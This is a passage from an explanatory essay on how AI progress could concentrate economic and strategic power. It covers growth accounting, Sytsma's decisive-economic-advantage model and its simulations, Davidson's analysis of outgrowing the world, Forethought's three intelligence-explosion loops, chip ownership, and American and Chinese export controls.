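R&D therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts investment in equipment separately from the research that made the equipment worth buying. In standard growth theory, higher productivity attracts more investment, and the full effect on output per worker is the productivity gain divided by labour's share. Erdil and Barnett use 0.6 for a closely related quantity, the response of output to labour. Dividing 0.4 by 0.6 gives about 0.67 points, which raises R&D's share to 35 per cent, still less than half.

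Erdil and Barnett add that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and that companies capture only part of the value of their own discoveries. An AI company seeking revenue would therefore sell to offices, shops and factories. They expect a takeoff that is "diffuse and salient", meaning that AI visibly changes a large share of the economy. Waves of automation would disrupt labour markets before AI transformed science, which would give voters and governments a warning and a motive to act.

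This order of events requires research to be hard to automate. Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, needed only abstract reasoning. An AI that could do the rest, such as preparing tissue samples and directing long studies, could probably do most other jobs too.

Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, however, because AI researchers handle no tissue samples and do most of their work on a computer. Erdil and Barnett's stronger point is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with the formula

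Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)R^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, C is computing power for experiments, R is research effort and a is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights and fixed computing power, the same σ in AI research would mean that even unlimited research effort raises output only about fivefold. If σ is 1 or more, output can keep growing without limit as research effort increases.

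Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so they call a runaway software loop unlikely but don't rule it out. A fivefold speed-up might not count as an explosion, but it would fit five years of software progress into one and give a developer a very large advantage over rivals that had not yet automated their research.

The greater difficulty is that economic value is not the same as power. The atomic bomb greatly increased American power in 1945 while adding almost nothing to the country's output. Similarly, an AI developer could earn nearly all its revenue from customer service but get most of its power from the small share of computing capacity it kept for research or hacking. Growth accounting can show where the money is likely to be, and that money gives companies a reason to sell access widely, but growth accounting cannot show that they will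 sell everything.

In a reply to readers of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong, one of its two authors agreed that AI will eventually match or surpass people in virtually every domain, but he did not think this weakened the thesis. The disagreement with believers in a fast takeoff is therefore mainly about the order in which AI takes over different kinds of work, rather than how capable it finally becomes.

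### How the United States overtook Britain

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence, has studied how earlier technologies changed the balance of power between countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, one that improves many industries at once, than on whether it dominates a new industry. Many historians and strategists instead think a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and taking the profits before others catch up. In Ding's account, the gains from spreading a technology take decades to arrive and depend more on a large supply of competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

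In his account of the period from 1870 to 1914, the United States pulled ahead in productivity while American science was still behind Europe's. If dominating the newest industries had been decisive, Germany would have been the strongest candidate to replace Britain as the leading economic power, since its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes and its universities led the world in chemistry.

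Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts. American armouries cut metal so precisely that any copy of a part would fit any gun. Manufacturers then used the same methods to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products, so an improvement in one industry could help the rest. The methods spread because many people knew how to use them. Land-grant colleges, which Congress began to fund in 1862, trained large numbers of practical engineers, and engineers agreed on common standards for screw threads and other basic parts. Britain had excellent machine builders but trained far fewer engineers, and its industries adopted the methods more slowly.

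Ding finds a similar pattern in Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. Japanese companies took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many observers expected Japan to become the leading economy. But American firms used computers across a wider range of industries, and Japan never overtook the United States.

If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in building models should matter much less than the ability of millions of firms to use them. A country could import the technology, train its workers and gain more than the country that invented it. This assumes that rivals can obtain the technology, that people remain the main constraint on using it, and that the competition lasts for decades. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the countries in each differed in many other ways.

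The most serious reply is that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the engineering itself, while no machine tool could design a better one without people. Countries needed engineers to adapt each earlier technology to local conditions, and training them took a generation. With such AI, a country could ease the shortage that Ding considers decisive by running more copies of a model. The advantage would then go to whoever had the best models and the chips to run them. AI would still need factories, electricity and permission to build, so the old pattern could persist in physical industry long after it had ended in software.

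Even if the pattern holds, it supports only part of the view that gradual progress spreads power. American machine tools spread across thousands of firms, and no single manufacturer controlled them. But the country where they spread fastest became the world's largest economy and eventually its dominant power.

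## The view that a gradual takeoff can still produce a dominant leader

A slow change can still leave one actor far ahead. The United States took decades to overtake Britain, and its lead didn't come from any single invention. Defenders of this view think AI could put one actor ahead in much less time and by a much larger margin. They accept that AI may improve without a sudden jump and that many firms will use it. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* says a very fast takeoff "would be sufficient, but not necessary" for one actor to dominate.

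### A 30-year lead in less time

Christiano once said he expects something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this forecast but still estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten every army of 1910 together, and iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if the world changed 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage. At 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 years, or under four months, would be enough, and technology companies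 often have leads that long.

Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian, and his examples show mainly that new weapons beat old ones. Converting 30 years to three also assumes that a leader could build and use its new weapons 10 times as fast as before, which is doubtful if AI speeds up design more than it speeds up shipbuilding.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the common objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has 100 secrets while its nearest rival has 60. The leader can draw on 1,100 ideas and the rival on 1,060, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries each year than the leader does. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader's stock of secret ideas also grows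 fastest.

The leader would have to keep its secrets for years. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep secrets more easily than a whole economy could. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. The company might not need to sell its best ideas to fund itself, since investors and parent companies had already paid for years of losses at laboratories such as DeepMind.

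He imagined a one-year lead that leaks and sales cut to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, they equal only five to 50 years. Most of that range falls short of the 30 years he had required.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he said his critics had missed. He had treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. Suppose rivals discover 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secrets, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rivals discover 1,000 ideas a year and catch up on those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 3,000 secrets. He concluded that if most progress comes from public research that helps everyone, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year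 lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

He therefore withdrew his claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. He also thought that a company doing about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain such a lead, since it would depend less on public ideas. Such a company might take control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns instead of fighting it. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. The remaining argument is narrower and depends on how much of its progress the leader makes by itself.

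### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

A leader could also stay ahead even if rivals copied its AI. It might earn more from the technology than they did, spend the income on chips and use the chips to earn still more. Tobias Sytsma of RAND models this process in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published in February 2026. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up. This is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a country can be far richer than another without being able to coerce it.

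Technological leads have usually faded. A short summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* cites Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, which rivals both eroded by imitation. It adds that catching up in technology is different from catching up in income. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Britain's output per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is now about 25 times Mali's, even though industrial technology eventually reached the whole world.

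Sytsma's model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which can be countries or alliances. AI can do any job that a person can, and it stays under human control. The model tracks four gaps between the two economies:

- The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy has put to work.
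- The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run AI.
- The capital gap, Δκ, is the difference in other machinery and buildings per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's amount divided by the follower's, so 0 means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Deployment is measured as z = ln(1 + ηa), where a is the number of AI workers per person and η is each AI worker's productivity relative to a human worker's. If η is 1, a leader with three AI workers per person has four units of labour per person and a follower with one AI worker per person has two, so Δz is ln(4/2), or 0.69.

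The income gap, Δy, combines these:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If the leader is short of hardware, Δh replaces Δz, because AI workers without chips produce nothing.

Three equations then give the yearly change in each of the first three gaps:

change in Δx = φ + λ₁Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λ₂Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

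change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λ₃Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
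| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | Productivity of an AI worker compared with a person | 1 to 16 |

A negative λ means the follower tends to catch up. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader build better AI, so the technology gap widens by itself.

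If investors respond at once, the capital gap matches the productivity gap, and the income gap becomes Δx + Δz. If they respond slowly, the capital gap changes each year by δ(Δy − Δκ), where δ is the rate at which capital wears out, between 0.07 and 0.12. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of an income gap but cannot prevent it.

### Learning from use and reinvesting in chips

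The leader can pull away even if λ₁ is negative and the follower is good at copying. When more people use an AI, its developer collects data and experience that improve it, and the improved AI attracts more use. Suppose hardware is plentiful. The technology gap keeps growing if learning from use outweighs copying, which means that βΔz is larger than −λ₁Δx. The deployment gap keeps growing if ρΔx is larger than −λ₂Δz. Multiplying the two conditions gives

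βρ > λ₁λ₂

If the follower closes a fifth of each gap per year, so that λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, the right-hand side is 0.04. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2, and shrinks if both are below 0.2. Nobody knows their values, and Sytsma acknowledges that there is no historical evidence for either.

Chips will often run out before this loop has gone very far. A second loop then takes over, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows more AI to run, and wider use improves the technology and raises income again. With investors responding at once, the lead grows if

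βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

A chip shortage slows the leader at first but can also protect its lead, because the richer economy can afford to expand its chip supply faster.

One numerical example uses Sytsma's illustrative settings for a "development flywheel". The follower catches up quickly (λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are all −0.2), but use and technology reinforce each other strongly (β and ρ are both 0.9) and the leader reinvests a great deal (μ is 0.1). For six months, the leader's head start adds to each gap at a rate of 0.5 a year. If we ignore feedback during that time, the leader ends with gaps of 0.25 in technology, deployment and hardware. The income gap is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the leader's income is about 1.6 times the follower's.

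When the head start ends, the technology gap still grows by 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.175 a year, because learning adds more to the gap than copying removes. The hardware gap is steady at first, since reinvestment adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year and the follower's catching up removes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The leader soon wants to run more AI than its chips allow, so hardware limits what it learns. But better technology keeps raising its income, and before long it adds chips faster than the follower can catch up. The last column below shows what happens if the leader puts none of its extra income into hardware.

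| Years after the head start | Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's | The same without reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 12.6 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 20 | nearly 2 million | 1.1 |

With unlimited chips, the leader would have become 100 times as rich as the follower in just over three years. The chip shortage delays this by about nine years but does not prevent it.

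This result requires heavy reinvestment. With the other settings unchanged, the lead grows only if μ is above about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means investing nearly 4 per cent of output in AI infrastructure. He based the bottom of his range, 0.003, on worldwide cloud spending of about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4 per cent of world output. The top of the range represents something like a wartime mobilisation.

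The last row of the table is absurd because the equations assume that the follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year, however large the gap gets. In reality, a follower has more to copy from a leader who is far ahead. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with settings drawn at random from the ranges above. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment. About 20 per cent of the runs converged, meaning the lead eventually faded. Between 39 and 62 per cent reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

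| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | 100-fold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |

In the remaining runs, the conditions for a self-reinforcing lead held, but after 20 years the leader was still only about 30 per cent richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the lead faded.

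Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λ₁. The loop from income to hardware produced the gap in 80 of the others, and the loop between use and learning in just two. In many runs that began with the loop between use and learning, chips soon ran short and the loop from income to hardware took over.

The headline shares are not probabilities, because most runs diverge as a result of the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 per cent of that range is positive. In this model, any positive value eventually makes the lead grow, whatever the other settings, including those for use, income and chips.

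About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of these (78 per cent) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (between 5 and 6 per cent). Someone who gives self-reinforcing technology a 10 per cent chance would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 per cent of the time, and someone who gives it a 90 per cent chance would expect one about 70 per cent of the time. These figures also depend on Sytsma's ranges for β, ρ and the other parameters, so they mainly show how much the outcome depends on λ₁.

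The upper limit of 0.50 is itself a guess built from several others. Software progress adds about 1.4 a year to the logarithm of AI capability, and Sytsma supposes that automated research makes it four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting difference between the two economies:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

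This calculation applies when only the leader has automated its research. The model keeps λ₁ constant for 20 years, so a run near the upper limit describes a follower that never automates its research. Followers a few months behind in AI would probably do so long before then.

In another respect, the results favour the gradual view more than they appear to. Sytsma calls every run with a positive λ₁ an "intelligence explosion", but the feedback can be mild. If λ₁ is 0.1 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the logarithm of the gap takes about seven years to double. Runs with self-reinforcing technology that reached a 100-fold income gap took about 10 years on average to get there. So a leader in the model usually needs AI that helps to improve AI, but not the takeoff of weeks or months that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described.

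### Whether a follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective of two policies was "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's supply of chips and other inputs while slowing its research and its learning from use. The figures below are the share of 100-fold gaps that the policy averted.

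| Strength of the policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

Where the strong policy failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in the first group and 6.9 years in the second. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", was meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Even its strong form prevented the gap in less than 1 per cent of the cases with self-reinforcing technology and about 19 per cent of the rest.

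*Decisive Economic Advantage* attributes the difference to where the policies take effect. Denying chips breaks the loop from income to hardware, but it has less effect on a leader whose technology improves itself. This explanation is reasonable, though the low success rates also reflect how strong Sytsma assumed the policies to be. The three versions of full-stack denial reduce λ₁ by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Positive values of λ₁ run up to 0.50, so these cuts would end self-reinforcement in 4, 8 and 12 per cent of that range, and the shares averted are only slightly lower. A cut of 0.25 would presumably have done far better, but nobody knows whether any real policy could reduce λ₁ that much.

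The 92.8 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs. The result also depends on the follower controlling something the leader cannot do without. The United States now uses export controls to hold back a rival that is behind it, but here the follower, already five times poorer, would have to restrict the leader.

When the follower began strong denial earlier, at a smaller gap, it averted about a quarter of the cases with self-reinforcing technology. But a harmless, temporary lead looks the same at that stage, so a government that acts early will sometimes end up in an unnecessary confrontation.

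### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma's leader pulls ahead because it learns more, earns more and buys more chips. A gap can also widen between two economies on the same growth path if their growth rate keeps rising, as in Davidson's hyperbolic formula. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give another example in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If output at time t is e^(t²), a leader one unit of time ahead produces about 20 times as much as the follower when the follower is at t = 1, and about 150 times as much when the follower is at t = 2.

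Growth might speed up like this if AI and robots could do nearly all work. Today, a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If robots could build and run factories, the firm could add robot workers along with machines, and any improvement in design would make the next round of building faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that an automated factory takes two years to build another and that three-quarters of these factories are building new ones. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They think the doubling time could later fall to months.

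Most economists do not expect growth to accelerate nearly this much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds that most are unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson applied the idea to countries. In his hyperbolic formula, a larger economy grows at a faster rate. Suppose two groups of countries produce 60 and 40 per cent of world output and do not trade with each other. By the time the larger group has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger produces 86 per cent of the total. Once the larger group has grown 100-fold, its share is 98 per cent, which it could reach without attacking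 anyone.

The first difficulty is that the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form the larger group and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to separate from the others without being outgrown. Davidson considers this possible because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25 to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

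However, no country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML and supplies from many other foreign companies, and an American government that stopped trading would have to recreate decades of their work. Davidson replies that even if ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep the same share of the total and could recover quickly in an economy that was doubling every year. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or demand better terms by threatening to stop.

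Partners might also hesitate to join such a plan. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding agreements could overcome this fear, and that the risk is smaller within a single country because its government can stop regions or firms from breaking away.

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell to German manufacturers, who have factories and skilled workers that the AI could direct. German factories might then build the first advanced robots, which German engineers could take apart to learn how they work, and the German government could tax the profits. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that were making its own companies rich. Davidson expects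 it to do so only in unusual circumstances, for example if a small group had seized power or if an alliance was determined to outgrow its authoritarian rivals.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay. He argued that if one country's AI made progress 100 times as fast as people do, German engineers would need months or years to understand its products, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson answered that the Germans would have capable AI too, perhaps bought from China or from competing American companies. But he accepted that a six-month gap during a rapid software explosion might amount to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying could then be too slow.

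By this point the two were discussing a fast takeoff combined with a factory build-out, because Kokotajlo's reply needs AI research to accelerate enormously inside one country. If progress stayed gradual, followers would always have AI nearly as good as the leader's and could use it to copy the leader. Davidson also pointed out that followers would catch up in AI once the software explosion reached its limits. Unless the leader had already built most of the world's useful machinery by then, it would face rivals with equally capable AI and more factories.

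A single company would also have limited time to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery and doubled it every month would pass that total in nine months. If it doubled the machinery once a year, which is closer to what he expects soon after human-level AI, it would take about nine years. He later decided that doublings could be faster because a software explosion would give the company much better AI. But $250 billion of machinery that doubled monthly during a six-month lead would reach only $16 trillion, so the doublings would have to speed up, and he still thought a company would probably fail.

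A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output might capture a similar share of the remaining energy by building in space first. Other countries could later match its technology, but most of the energy would already be taken.

A country with a far larger economy than others might still be unable to control them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. The same objection applies to the 100-fold gap in Sytsma's model. Davidson called this an oversight in his essay, but replied that a country that rich would eventually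 develop technology that could disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Until then, those rivals could refuse its demands, however much poorer they were.

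## The view that power goes to the owners of scarce inputs

A country or company that wants to outgrow its rivals needs chips, factories and electricity, and it rarely owns all of them. On this view, power goes to whoever owns the input in shortest supply, because everyone else must accept the owner's terms or do without. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI and Europe, similarly assumes that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that already owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power.

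Which input is scarcest depends on how AI improves. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill describe three ways AI could speed up its own progress, each of which would give power to a different group.

### Three feedback loops

In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and ways to use a finished model, and these produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same number of factories then produces more powerful chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the production lines.

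| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, and many months to print the chips | 65% | Million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

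A loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the output. For software, the best guess is that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the odds of acceleration are about even. In chip technology, each past doubling of research inputs went with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The figure would be lower for AI, which would supply only the thinking and not the laboratory equipment, but probably not below one. Chip production, like the self-building factories described earlier, would accelerate if robots improved their own design at all, unless raw materials ran short.

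The three authors put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three. They call the numbers very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. A supplier's refusal to sell is another such obstacle, so the odds describe what could happen if nobody used their leverage.

The estimate of a trillion-fold gain from software has two parts. The paper assumes that the first AI as good as the best human experts will need 10²⁹ operations to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would then save a factor of 100,000. The remaining factor of ten million is a guess about how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency. A trillion-fold gain is about 40 doublings, which would take ten years at the recent pace of one every three months.

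### Who controls each type of explosion

If the software loop alone is enough, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms when it begins, because nobody could make new chips quickly enough to change the result. Forethought expects this type of takeoff to happen first in the United States, and power could end up with one country or even one company if the gains were large.

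If software progress also needs better chips to keep accelerating, the owners of chips and algorithms remain in direct control but depend on the companies that make chips. Those companies are spread across Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. AI would probably automate their work later than software research, because their experiments are physical and much of their expertise passes from master to apprentice inside firms that AI developers do not own.

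Some suppliers would keep their leverage longer than others. A factory can often start making chips from a new design without delay, but a new ASML machine has to be built and installed first. A developer whose AI was good at engineering could therefore probably replace Nvidia's designers well before it could do without ASML or TSMC.

If acceleration also requires more factories, which the paper calls a full-stack explosion, then mines, power stations and construction firms matter too. China and the Gulf states become much more important because they can expand industry quickly and have permissive regulation. The three authors expect power to be spread most widely in this case because so many countries would be involved.

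That conclusion is less secure than the rest, since one participant can dominate even when there are many. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as having both a protected home market and vast production capacity, a combination that the United States could match only as part of a coalition. If most of the new factories were Chinese, a full-stack explosion could concentrate power in China.

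### Gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

The paper sketches three scenarios that combine these loops. In the gradual one, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as AI and robots expand the whole chip industry, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. Chip suppliers have the most leverage at the start because each year's progress depends on their deliveries, but their customers have years to build alternatives. Later, the advantage shifts to the countries that can build factories and power stations fastest.

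The bumpy scenario begins with a rapid software explosion that slows after raising effective compute about 1,000-fold, roughly the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. During the explosion, the developer that started it has most of the leverage and suppliers have little. Once the gains slow, other developers can catch up in software, and chip makers regain their bargaining power. The original leader's best opportunity comes between these two phases, when it could offer its AI to chip makers in return for most of their output. This would exchange a temporary advantage in software for a longer-lasting one in hardware.

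In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a million-fold over some months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip technology and production so much that the next explosion starts before the first has visibly slowed. Suppliers then have very little time when refusing to supply the first developer would matter. That developer could keep its leverage throughout, but it would still need someone's factories to make the first new chips, and the government of the country hosting them could stop it.

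### Who has the chips

Most AI computing power belongs to a few American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The companies that build the best models often rent computing power from them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

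Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer was using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
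| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

At the end of 2025, no developer was far ahead of the next in chips, so a software explosion would not have had an obvious winner based on chips alone. Anthropic's position is awkward because Google both rents computing capacity to it and competes with it. SpaceX has also begun to rent capacity to Anthropic and Google.

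Computing power is divided much less equally among countries than among the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes China's share hard to measure. A median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's total. That total would then be about two million, only slightly more than OpenAI was using.

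Ownership is even more concentrated further up the supply chain. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of total computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's biggest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

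### American and Chinese export controls

The United States lets Chinese companies buy some good AI chips but not the best ones. President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as far more powerful than anything else American firms sell to China. He declined to allow the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip for the Chinese market. Forkast reports that since January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth case by case.

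According to records that a congressional committee released in November, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and the department approved about a quarter of them, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026), so the approvals are not evidence of deliveries. The approved chips would add more than 40 per cent to China's stock at the end of 2025 if all of them arrived and each matched an H100.

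Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, except for American companies running data centres there. Overseas data centres that already supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days to get a licence.

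The rule also limits the covered computing power at each data centre, or group of linked data centres, unless the department approves more. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of speed used in American export rules. Chips eligible for case-by-case review must score below 21,000, so the limit equals about 570 chips at the top of that range, while a leading developer uses a million or more.

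China published its own draft controls on 16 October 2026. They would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents that serve defence or core government work, and methods for designing AI chips with stacked components.

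China's draft export controls distinguish between transferring a technology and letting foreigners use it as a service. Some online services would fall outside the controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft was published. China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

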